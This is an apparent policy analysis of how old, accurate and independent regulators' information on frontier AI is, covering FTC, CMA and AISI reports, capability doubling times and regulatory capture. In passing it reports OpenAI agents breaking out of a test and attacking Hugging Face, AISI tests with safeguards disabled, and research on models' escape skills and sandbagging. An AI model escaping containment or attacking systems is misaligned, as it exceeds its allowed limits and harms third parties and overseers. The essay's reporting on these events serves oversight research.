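An agency choosing between a single study, an updated review, regular reports and its own tests can work out in advance how old its information will be. Suppose that reports appear every T months and that each one describes the world as it was L months before publication. On publication day the evidence is L months old. It then ages by a month every month until the next report replaces it, when it is L + T months old. If officials consult the reports at an even rate, the average information age is halfway between those two figures:

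- average age = L + T/2
- maximum age = L + T

With a report every six months and a three-month lag, officials use information that is on average 6 months old (3 + 6/2) and at worst 9 months old. Australia's digital platforms inquiry came close to these numbers, with reports every six months and a delay of about 12 weeks before the last one became public.

A one-off study has no successor. Its evidence is L + t months old t months after publication, and that figure grows without limit.

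By this formula, cutting a month from the lag lowers the average age of the information by a month, while cutting a month from the interval lowers it by only two weeks. If an agency publishes every three months with a three-month lag, its information is 4.5 months old on average. If it publishes every six months with a one-month lag, the average is 4 months. So an agency with a few spare staff should probably assign them to drafting and clearance before it promises more reports.

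T also has to be the interval between measurements of the same thing. Most of the Australian reports covered different subjects, so someone interested only in app marketplaces waited years for an update, not six months. France's series of separate studies has the same problem.

The assumption that people consult reports at an even rate is only roughly right. A minister who reads a report in the week it comes out gets information about L months old. The formula best describes an official who consults the report in an emergency, which could happen at any point in the cycle.

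### How far a growing figure falls behind

If a quantity doubles every D months, a figure A months old is too low by a factor of 2<sup>A/D</sup>. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every eight months. At that pace, a figure six months old is too low by a factor of about 1.7, and one twelve months old by about 2.8. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which makes the errors much larger.

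| Age of the figure | Too low by a factor of (doubling every 8 months) | Too low by a factor of (doubling every 4.7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 9 months | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 24 months | 8 | 34 |

A publication schedule that was adequate in 2025 may therefore be inadequate now. To keep the average error at 1.7 with the faster doubling time, an agency would have to cut the average age from six months to about three and a half. With a three-month lag, it would have to publish a new report every month.

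Officials could try to correct an old figure by multiplying it by the expected growth, which works if the growth rate is stable. But an official who did this in mid-May 2026 with a figure from the end of October 2025, using the published doubling time of eight months, would have multiplied by about 1.8. The faster trend implied a multiplier of about 2.6, so the corrected figure would still have been a third too low.

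The doubling time is uncertain. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which used a similar method with ten professional security experts. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 but 9.8 months since 2019, so the estimate depends on the starting date. This may also explain some of AISI's revision, because its first estimate used results going back to early 2023 and its second started in late 2024, though AISI treats the change as an acceleration. The recent estimates, including METR's 4.2 months for software tasks, imply that a year-old figure would be too low by a factor of about four to seven.

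### The reports in December 2026

The ages below are for the main public reports at the start of December 2026, counted from each report's evidence date. For Japan, that is the day the consultation closed, although staff added some news from January 2025.

| Work | Evidence date | Published | Lag | Age in December 2026 | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US study of AI partnerships | September 2024 | 17 January 2025 | 3½ months | 26 months | None, study closed |
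| UK review of foundation models | Early 2024 | 11 April 2024 | Up to 3 months | About 33 months | "From time to time" |
| Japanese study, ver. 1.0 | 22 November 2024 | June 2025 | 6 to 7 months | 24 months | No date |
| Australian AI snapshot | Early December 2025 | December 2025 | Under a month | 12 months | No date |
| UK trends report on AI tests | October 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 1½ months | 13 months | No date |

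All five are at least a year old and none has a date for its successor, so for now the iterative reviews are ageing just as the closed American study is. The oldest evidence in the table comes from a review designed to be updated. The CMA completed one cycle in almost seven months, from September 2023 to April 2024. If it had kept that pace with a three-month lag, its readers would now have information about six and a half months old on average.

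The table understates how current AISI's results are. By late October 2026 AISI had not listed a second trends report among its posts, but it had published separate results on computing limits, open models, cheating and several new systems. An official who follows those posts has much newer information than one who reads only the trends report. Ministers may get even newer information through AISI's private reporting. The 4.7-month estimate reached the public after a three-month lag.

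The newest of these results shows how much an annual report can miss. Models first completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in April 2026, and AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest of them, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, failed every time. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results.

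In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh wrote that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the agency now considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. FromIT sells security services and has an interest in repeating this, but the advice is consistent with AISI's figures. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would have grown about fivefold since the end of 2025. Agencies could usefully include an expiry date when they publish a risk assessment.

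The better test of whether the competition reports are still right is to compare what officials warned about with what happened. The reports' age alone can't settle this, because contract terms and market shares don't change drastically every few months.

### The warning about OpenAI's exclusive cloud

On 17 January 2025, FTC staff repeated Microsoft's and OpenAI's description of Microsoft as OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider". In the section on areas to watch, which Commissioner Ferguson told readers to skip, staff warned that such terms could keep a developer from switching to another cloud or using several, and that this effect might last even after a partnership ended.

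Four days later Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusivity over new computing capacity had become a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that the change let OpenAI work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project that the companies announced the same day. OpenAI's programming interface, through which other businesses use its models, remained exclusive to Microsoft's cloud.

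The new terms also changed. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal, and that US national security customers could use the programming interface on any cloud. Microsoft says that under a later amendment OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Microsoft's first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. In January 2025 Microsoft had written that its exclusivity over the programming interface would last for the length of its contract, to 2030, so the company's own account of its long-term terms also went out of date.

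Staff described the exclusivity correctly, but the description was out of date within a week. Their warning about it has not come true. OpenAI got out of the restriction in stages while the partnership continued.

Staff also warned that spending commitments and other terms together could turn developers into long-term customers of their partners. This warning has proved more accurate. In October 2025 OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, about 18 times what Microsoft had reportedly invested by the time of the study. OpenAI is now allowed to buy elsewhere, but it has promised Microsoft a very large share of its future spending. Switching is also slow for technical reasons that changing the contract doesn't remove. Staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after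 the first deal.

Regulators' attention may have helped loosen the terms, since several governments had been examining the partnership for a year. If so, the warning looks wrong partly because it helped prevent what it predicted. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI needed more computers than Microsoft could supply. In July 2024 Microsoft's executives had told investors that they were "constrained on AI capacity".

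Outsiders have less evidence about the other concerns in the FTC's report. Japan found that the general chip supply had improved, but this doesn't show whether any cloud provider left other developers short of chips. Only the companies know whether the providers used their partners' confidential information to build competing products.

One official could have kept an accurate record of the change in exclusivity on a web page, without a compulsory inquiry, because the companies announced each new version of the terms. But announcements leave out a great deal. In January 2025 Microsoft called OpenAI's new cloud commitment "large" without giving a figure, and the later amendment capped OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at an undisclosed amount. An agency would need its legal powers to learn such details, and would then have to follow the announcements to learn when they had changed.

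### Three British warnings and an industry study

The three risks the CMA identified in April 2024 were withheld inputs, customers steered to large firms' own AI, and partnerships that entrench those firms. The most current attempt to describe the market since then comes from the industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of communications and technology firms, commissioned the consultancy RBB Economics to assess competition at every layer of AI. CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026) came out on 12 November and covers developments through October, so its lag was under two weeks, shorter than for any government report in the table.

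RBB's economists concluded that the evidence was consistent with effective competition, and that vigilance was better than broad, pre-emptive regulation. The main figures are in a press release by Jones (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*:

- The price of AI as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about 40 cents by the end of 2025.
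- The top place on a well-known coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months.
- In 2025, 28 firms launched more than 90 models between them.
- Startups took about 63 per cent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 per cent the year before.
- Of the companies using AI, 78 per cent used at least two families of models.
- On one gateway, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, the three largest American developers' share of usage fell from about 72 to 29 per cent in the year to June 2026.

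This is substantial evidence, and the numbers aren't wrong just because an interested party paid for them. They make it hard to argue that a single company controls the market for models, because most customers use several suppliers, which they would not do if they were stuck with their first.

The price figures are weaker evidence of competition than they seem. Even a monopolist usually cuts prices when its costs fall, so distinguishing competition from falling costs would require data on profit margins. The figures also hold quality fixed at the level of an old model, but customers who want the newest agents buy a different product and use much more of it. AISI found that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week.

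If the leading developer changes every two months, that is good evidence that no developer can relax, but the lead could be moving among the same few firms. The number of models is also limited as evidence, because the CMA was never worried about a lack of models.

The strongest evidence on the other side is the French competition authority's estimate that three American developers held more than 84 per cent of the market for AI agents in May 2026. The gateway figure of 29 per cent is for June, only a month later. Both can be right, because they cover different users. People who use a gateway have chosen a tool for switching between models, and many of them want the cheapest one. The authority looked at agents in general, including the assistants that millions of people open every day out of habit. The French figure is more relevant to a regulator worried about consumers, while the gateway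 may be a fair guide for one worried about small software companies.

Startups' share of revenue is probably the best evidence against the CMA's second risk, because large firms should have been gaining share if they were successfully steering business customers to their own AI. But the figure depends heavily on whether developers like OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups, and it dates from 2025, before xAI bought Cursor and Meta bought Conductor. Two purchases don't establish a trend, but a startup's revenue counts as the buyer's once the sale is complete.

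On the first of the CMA's three risks, there is little public sign that anyone has withheld chips from rivals, although the market still depends on one main supplier. On the second, business customers can still choose freely, but the effect on consumers is harder to judge because established firms have only recently begun putting agents into products with very large audiences. On the third, the best-known partnership has become looser, but without a newer count from the CMA it is unclear whether partnerships as a whole have become more or less of a problem.

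The CMA's staff chose sensible things to watch but gave no measure for telling later whether matters had got worse. Nearly every warning in the British and American reports contains a "could" or a "might". Such a warning can never turn out false, so it is much less useful to a minister deciding whether to act on the next one.

### What AISI's tests suggested would happen

AISI's staff wrote that their trends report was not a forecast, but some of its statements can be compared with later events. They called the eight-month doubling time "an estimated upper bound", meaning that the true figure might be shorter, and warned that their tests might generally underestimate what models could do. The 2026 results showed that the report had erred in that direction.

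AISI also reported that models were improving at some of the skills they would need to escape human control, but that there was not yet evidence of them copying themselves or deliberately doing badly on tests of their own accord. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. This was neither of the two behaviours AISI had looked for, so it did not contradict that finding. AISI's more general warning proved correct sooner than most officials probably expected.

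AISI staff's statements are easier to check than the competition agencies' because they contain quantities, dates and named behaviours. They also cover a narrower subject, and counting how many steps of an attack a model completed does not require defining a market first.

### Whether speed cost quality

Each of the three main kinds of evidence can establish something the others can't, and their differences in speed have little to do with how careful the officials are.

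Documents that companies are compelled to hand over are the best source on motives and terms. FTC staff learned from them that one cloud provider regarded its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own model could compete. Another expected a "crystal ball" that would show years ahead what equipment AI would need. One wanted to make sure that a major developer wasn't training its models only on a competitor's chips, and one company described employees posted to its partner as the main way of passing on technical knowledge. Regulators would not learn this from a consultation or from testing a chatbot. However, a memo is evidence only of what executives thought when they wrote it.

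Consultations and interviews reach many more people, including customers and small rivals who never receive a legal order. They are good at showing that a widely shared worry has faded, and Japan's correction on chip supply came from such evidence. It is harder to use them to prove that a particular company did something wrong, because people who know about it may be afraid to speak.

Direct tests are the fastest and the most precise. The British and American testers had results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. A test also produces evidence that belongs to the government, so officials can rerun the test or check the records when someone disputes the result. However, a test only shows what a model does under the testers' conditions, and the result depends on the computing limit they set and whether the model cheated. It provides no information about contracts, prices or intentions.

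As far as outsiders can tell, the quicker reports do not contain more mistakes than the slower ones. Australia's snapshot had the shortest lag of the government reports. Its main weakness was that staff relied on developers' descriptions of their own products, and six more months without new sources would not have fixed that. Japan's report had the longest lag and still used a market share for Nvidia from 2023. The FTC spent almost a year on three partnerships, and its factual findings have held up where the public can check them, but the extra time did not help staff foresee that OpenAI's exclusivity was about to end. AISI's faster doubling time was already behind the newest models when it was published.

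The main drawback of the faster reports was that they covered less. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking and used only some of the usual tests. Covering less for the sake of speed is worthwhile as long as the agency describes the gaps, as the testers did. But speed can also make a report false, as an early report on Moltbook would have been.

Repetition can also improve quality over time, because a team that expects to test again next quarter has a reason to record its mistakes and a chance to correct them. In May 2026 AISI admitted that its evidence did not show how well models would do against defended systems. By December it had built a better-protected network and could partly answer that question, although a simulated network is still not a real company with staff watching for intruders.

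All of this comes from a handful of reports, and much of the American one can't be checked, so it is a weak basis for a general rule. It does suggest that agencies shouldn't assume a slower study will be more accurate.

### Checking the studies afterwards

Competition agencies usually evaluate their work by estimating how much money it saved consumers. The CMA, for example, publishes such an estimate every year. This approach suits an inquiry that ends with a price cap or a ban on a hidden fee, but it is of little use for the studies of AI, which have mostly produced principles, guidance and lists of concerns. It also doesn't test whether the agency described the market correctly, since an agency can save people a lot of money on the basis of a partly mistaken report.

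The industry's study of November 2026 is close to an outside audit of the regulators' warnings, but the regulated firms' trade association paid for it. Academics could check the public parts of each report more independently. Only the FTC's own staff could check its confidential findings, and even they would need new orders to find out which terms are still in force.

An accuracy check can be a small project. Two years after publishing a study, an agency could list its main factual statements, mark each as still true, no longer true or unknown, and date every change. Japan's note to the OECD already does much of this. The obvious place for the CMA to start is its count of more than 90 partnerships, since its staff know how they reached that number and could repeat the count.

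Warnings would have to be more specific before anyone could grade them in the same way. The FTC's staff could have written that they would be concerned if a partnered developer was still buying nearly all its computing power from its partner two years later. They had the confidential figures to set a sensible threshold, and they could have published the test without revealing any company's share. Someone at the Commission could then have checked the result by January 2027.

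## Dependence on the companies and the risk of capture

A report can be recent and correct and still mislead a minister if the companies decided what the agency could examine. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. According to the law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the risk grows where technology changes fast, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All of this is true of AI. Officials who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, often the AI companies themselves.

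An agency can depend on companies without being captured. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A testing unit that needs a developer's permission to see a model is dependent on that developer, but by this definition it is captured only if it softens or drops a finding to keep the permission. Outsiders can usually see the dependence, but they can rarely tell whether anyone softened a finding.

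### Six ways to lose independence

| Route | Most exposed approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the company's own data | Regular reporting | The developer finds the incident, classifies it and describes it |
| Needing permission for access | Testing units | Only the developer can supply an unreleased model |
| Staff moving between the two | Testing units | Agencies and developers want the same few engineers |
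| Funding and partnerships | Testing units | Companies can offer computing power, data and specialist help |
| Lobbying | Regular reporting | Legislators have to agree the definitions and thresholds |
| Political pressure | Testing units, and reviews that an agency starts itself | Leaders can redirect or stop them without passing a law |

Testing units, which appear in four of the six rows, have the most current results, but they get them by working closely with developers. Regular reporting appears only twice, but reliance on company data is a serious weakness, as California's officials found after the attack on Hugging Face.

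Single studies face most of these pressures, but for a shorter time. Company lawyers can argue over the questions, and new leaders can drop a study before it comes out. The FTC published its study of AI partnerships on 17 January 2025, three days before the presidency changed hands. Commissioner Ferguson, who had voted against the section on areas to watch, then became chair. If staff had needed another month, the public might never have seen that section. Once a study is out, other people will probably remember it even if a new chair ignores it.

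Repeated contact makes officials better at their job, as the quick assessment of Kimi K3 showed. It also gives both sides a reason not to quarrel, since the agency wants to see the next model and the company wants to avoid bad publicity. The CMA did not say which terms Meta changed for its personal agent. That may have been a sensible concession to get a quick result, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how hard the agency pushed.

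A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they can produce more numbers than anyone else. The staffer compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Government testers help here because they produce their own figures. But the staffer also thought that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. This may be because the experts spotted bad ideas or because they brought the industry's assumptions with them.

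### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024. Two were current or former congressional staff, and the rest came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

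In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, ten named academic research, and nine named companies' control over what information they release. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They worried mainly that industry would obtain weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory large firms seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals.

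These numbers show what well-placed people worried about, but they do not measure how much influence companies had. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union enforced any rules on general-purpose AI. One expert predicted that the people who wrote the first AI rules would be especially attractive to companies. Another compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts either had ties to the industry or wanted to join it. Wei and colleagues also report that industry employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One interviewee put industry's share of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year at 77 per cent.

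More recent work covers more material but uses a looser definition of capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways companies capture regulation into 27 types and identifies 249 examples in 100 news articles. According to the researchers' summary, the articles appeared around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The two most common groups of examples involved people shaping the public argument, for instance by saying that regulation stifles innovation, and companies breaking or stretching existing laws on matters such as copyright and privacy.

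Birhane and colleagues think that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but they also write that their study does not measure how far it occurs, and its 249 examples can't settle that question. Articles about a political fight over regulation will naturally quote people who oppose regulation. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced a regulator, so many of these examples would fall outside the definition that Wei and colleagues use. The list of types is more useful than the count, because an agency could check its own practices against it.

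Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the interests of teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, and that a central AI regulator would be open to pressure from all of them. Excluding developers may therefore not be enough to prevent capture. This matters less for collecting facts, because those other groups do not control access to the models.

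### The White House and the British testers

In September 2026 the American government interrupted the voluntary arrangement under which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September and traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Politico relied on that official and one other unnamed person, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026),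 but a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026) described this in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to some American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access.

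On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By 1 December AISI had published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help.

The episode shows that the British testers need consent from the American government as well as from the companies. A request was apparently enough to stop the sharing, and AISI had no legal right it could invoke against it. The American reason is understandable, since a government might well want to fix its own networks before a model that can attack them reaches more people.

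The episode does not show that the companies wanted to avoid British tests, or that AISI had softened its findings to keep its access. Anthropic may have been glad of the excuse or may have regretted the delay, and its announcement is consistent with both. AISI has published that it got past every system's safeguards, and it named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its own incident report. A captured tester would probably have been more discreet, although AISI also shares some weaknesses only with developers and officials, and outsiders cannot know what those were.

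### Pressure from an agency's own government

The American testers have less trouble getting access but are closer to politicians. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later made the request about the British testers. The administration now plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser.

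The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the next resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

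Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. So far nobody has shown that officials changed a finding. The centre's silence is better evidence of a problem, but it began before the plan to move the three officials became public. Departing leaders and a staff shortage could also stop a small organisation from publishing. Whatever the cause, the public cannot use unpublished tests to check a company's account of its own model.

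The change of direction at Britain's competition authority, the CMA, was more open. In January 2025 the government replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr as interim chair. Gurr had run Amazon's British business until 2020, and Amazon is one of the companies whose AI partnerships the CMA had been counting. Jonathan Reynolds, then business secretary, explained that the government wanted regulators to support economic growth with pro-business decisions.

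There is no public evidence that Amazon asked for the change. The CMA had already decided in September 2024 that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside its merger powers. The AI review had also missed its promised autumn 2024 update before Gurr arrived, so his appointment can't explain why the update never came out. In July 2025, the independent panel that ran the CMA's cloud computing inquiry recommended that the CMA consider investigating Amazon and Microsoft under its newer powers over digital markets.

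The replacement does show that a government can change the priorities of a formally independent agency by changing the person at the top. Staff do not need an instruction to drop a subject, because they can see which kind of chair ministers prefer. Choosing a former executive of a large technology company made that message stronger, even if Gurr handled every decision fairly. A minister who wants the CMA to encourage growth is entitled to say so, and voters can judge the policy. If a review of AI slowly loses priority, voters will find that harder to judge because nobody announces it.

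### People who change jobs

Few people understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it, and they change jobs often. The Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, by Ziosi and 12 co-writers, discloses that six of its 18 writers and advisers had changed jobs by the time it came out in November 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI. Michael Chen had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives developers' incident reports. The other three had moved to a charitable funder or a research institute.

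These disclosures are better than most, and they state that the work was complete before most of the moves. They do not state when anyone began talking to a new employer, so readers cannot tell whether a writer was hoping for a job at a company while drafting advice about it. There is no sign that any of them was. Chen's move also benefits the state, which has gained someone who has studied the law closely.

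Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised a more troubling European case. Cédric O, a former French minister responsible for digital policy, became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped it. The problem was more that he used his experience and contacts to change the rules for his new employer than that he had taken a job in industry.

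Testing units face an extra danger because a tester who leaves to work for a developer takes along knowledge of the secret tests, even without copying any files.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also depends on people inside the company who will answer questions. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published its findings in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

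The three give different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

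OpenAI denies this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

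Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the researchers have an interest in their own version. A company may properly dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even someone who does important safety work. But either way, staff will probably say less to evaluators if they cannot tell which conversations are safe. The three researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

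This weakness matters to governments that rely on outside evaluators. OpenAI chose METR and decided what it could see. California's whistleblower law protects some employees who warn the authorities, but METR is a private organisation, so the law would probably not cover an employee's ordinary conversation with it.

### Which safeguards governments have tried

The FTC and the European Commission can both demand documents, and the AI Act also lets the Commission require access to a model in order to evaluate it. Such rights would help a testing unit when a developer is reluctant, but they would help less when the obstacle is another government. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A legal right might also make developers less willing to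 share anything the law did not list. Even so, an agency with a legal right of access risks much less by publishing a result that embarrasses a developer.

Anyone can look for signs of favouritism in the French competition authority's shopping experiment, because its questions, data and code are public. By contrast, the American government's voluntary testing framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it in September. Testing units have good reason to hide the exact tasks in a test of hacking or biological knowledge, but much less reason to hide how they choose models, what access they received or whether a developer saw the results before publication. They could publish those facts with every report.

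In theory, several overseers are harder to capture than one. *Both eyes open* (2023) makes this argument for a market of private regulators with overlapping responsibilities, though it does not model capture or claim to solve it. Governments have tried something similar with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which British and American testers both assessed. But both could test those models because the developers let anyone download them. With unreleased American models, a second tester may need permission from the same company and, as events in September showed, from the same White House.

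Cooling-off rules already exist for government officials in general. US federal law, for example, bars senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year after they leave, but it does not stop them from working for a company the department oversees. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter ethics rules with better enforcement. One of their interviewees thought that checks for conflicts of interest were less rigorous in AI than in older fields because ethics offices did not understand the industry. A long ban on taking any industry job would be a mistake for testing units, because engineers would hesitate to join and the government would lose the expertise it needs to question developers. A shorter wait for staff who know the secret tests, and a duty to disclose when job talks begin, would do less harm.

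Secure budgets are one safeguard against capture. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money. A developer may well prefer a competent voluntary tester to a strict regulator, but that is not a reason to refuse the request. A company can benefit as much from an agency that is too poorly funded to notice problems as from one that has been captured. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that regulators failed for years to act on racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook because they did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to respond.

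Britain's Financial Conduct Authority funds its work with compulsory fees from the firms it regulates, so it does not rely on an annual grant from ministers. A similar fee on frontier developers could give a testing unit secure funding, provided that a law set the amount and no company could withhold payment after a bad result. Neither Britain nor the United States funds its AI testers this way. The fee would not stop a president from choosing the director, so the director would also need a fixed term.

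## Whether better information changes the oversight of frontier developers

Current, accurate and independent information helps only if a government acts on it. In Australia, for example, the competition regulator, the ACCC, recommended new rules for large digital platforms in the fifth of its ten reports, which was due in September 2022. Designated platforms would have to follow mandatory codes of conduct for each kind of service. The government accepted the ACCC's finding that existing competition law was not enough, but in December 2025, more than three years later, the regulator was still urging ministers to put the regime in place.

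The reports did change ministers' stated opinion, but a lack of information was not what delayed the law, because the ACCC delivered five more reports and a snapshot on AI while it waited. The delay also held up the lasting monitoring role that the ACCC wants, which would be part of the same regime. The ACCC also asked the government to properly fund a forum where Australian regulators share what they know about digital platforms, and to make it permanent.

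### Britain and Microsoft's business software

Britain's competition authority, the CMA, has had comparable powers since January 2025. It can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity where the company has substantial and entrenched market power, and can then set rules for how the company behaves there. In October 2025 it gave this status to Google in search, and then to Apple and Google in mobile platforms.

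On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed the same status for Microsoft's business software. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products, and the designation could lead to rules on bundling and on compatibility with other companies' software (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The CMA is also asking whether rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, can compete (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*).

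The CMA still has to decide whether to designate Microsoft, and has until 13 February 2027 to do so. The web page for its *Proposed decision* (2026) has been labelled "consultation outcome" since 2 December, but the CMA published only the responses it had received that day. Designation alone would not change anything Microsoft does, because each rule would need separate work. The CMA's roadmap lists cloud licensing, compatibility, AI features and security software as possible subjects for these rules, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

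In April 2024 the CMA's review of foundation models warned that firms with a strong position in office software might steer customers towards their own AI. The Microsoft investigation is a test of that warning, and the proposal came 30 months later. It is hard to know how much the review contributed, because companies were complaining about Microsoft's licences and bundles long before generative AI, and the panel that studied cloud computing had separately recommended that the CMA consider using these powers. The review probably helped officials to include AI in a case they would have opened anyway. The result was quicker and clearer with Meta, which changed its terms after the CMA contacted it about the personal agent Muse.

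### The FTC's subpoenas

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News. It had begun the inquiry that summer and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices.

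Both companies had also received orders in the 2024 partnerships study, but there is no public sign that it led to the subpoenas. Its five requests covered contracts, cloud spending and influence over a partner's decisions, and none concerned safety. The timing suggests that the year's incidents prompted the new inquiry. At most, the study gave FTC staff some practice in questioning these companies and a better idea of which documents they keep.

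None of these cases clearly shows a government changing a decision because of facts it had collected about AI. Incidents and old complaints seem to have done more to prompt action, and the information became useful once officials had decided to look.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The four approaches are easier to compare on the single question of how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research. If models start to improve twice as fast, officials' figures about them will go out of date faster too.

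Outsiders get most of their evidence from what developers publish. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work, citing public benchmarks and some internal data. Thomas Kwa, of the evaluator METR, used one of these figures to estimate how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers, but noted that others at METR disagreed with his modelling. Figures for code output are particularly hard to interpret. One reader in the discussion said that AI let his team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

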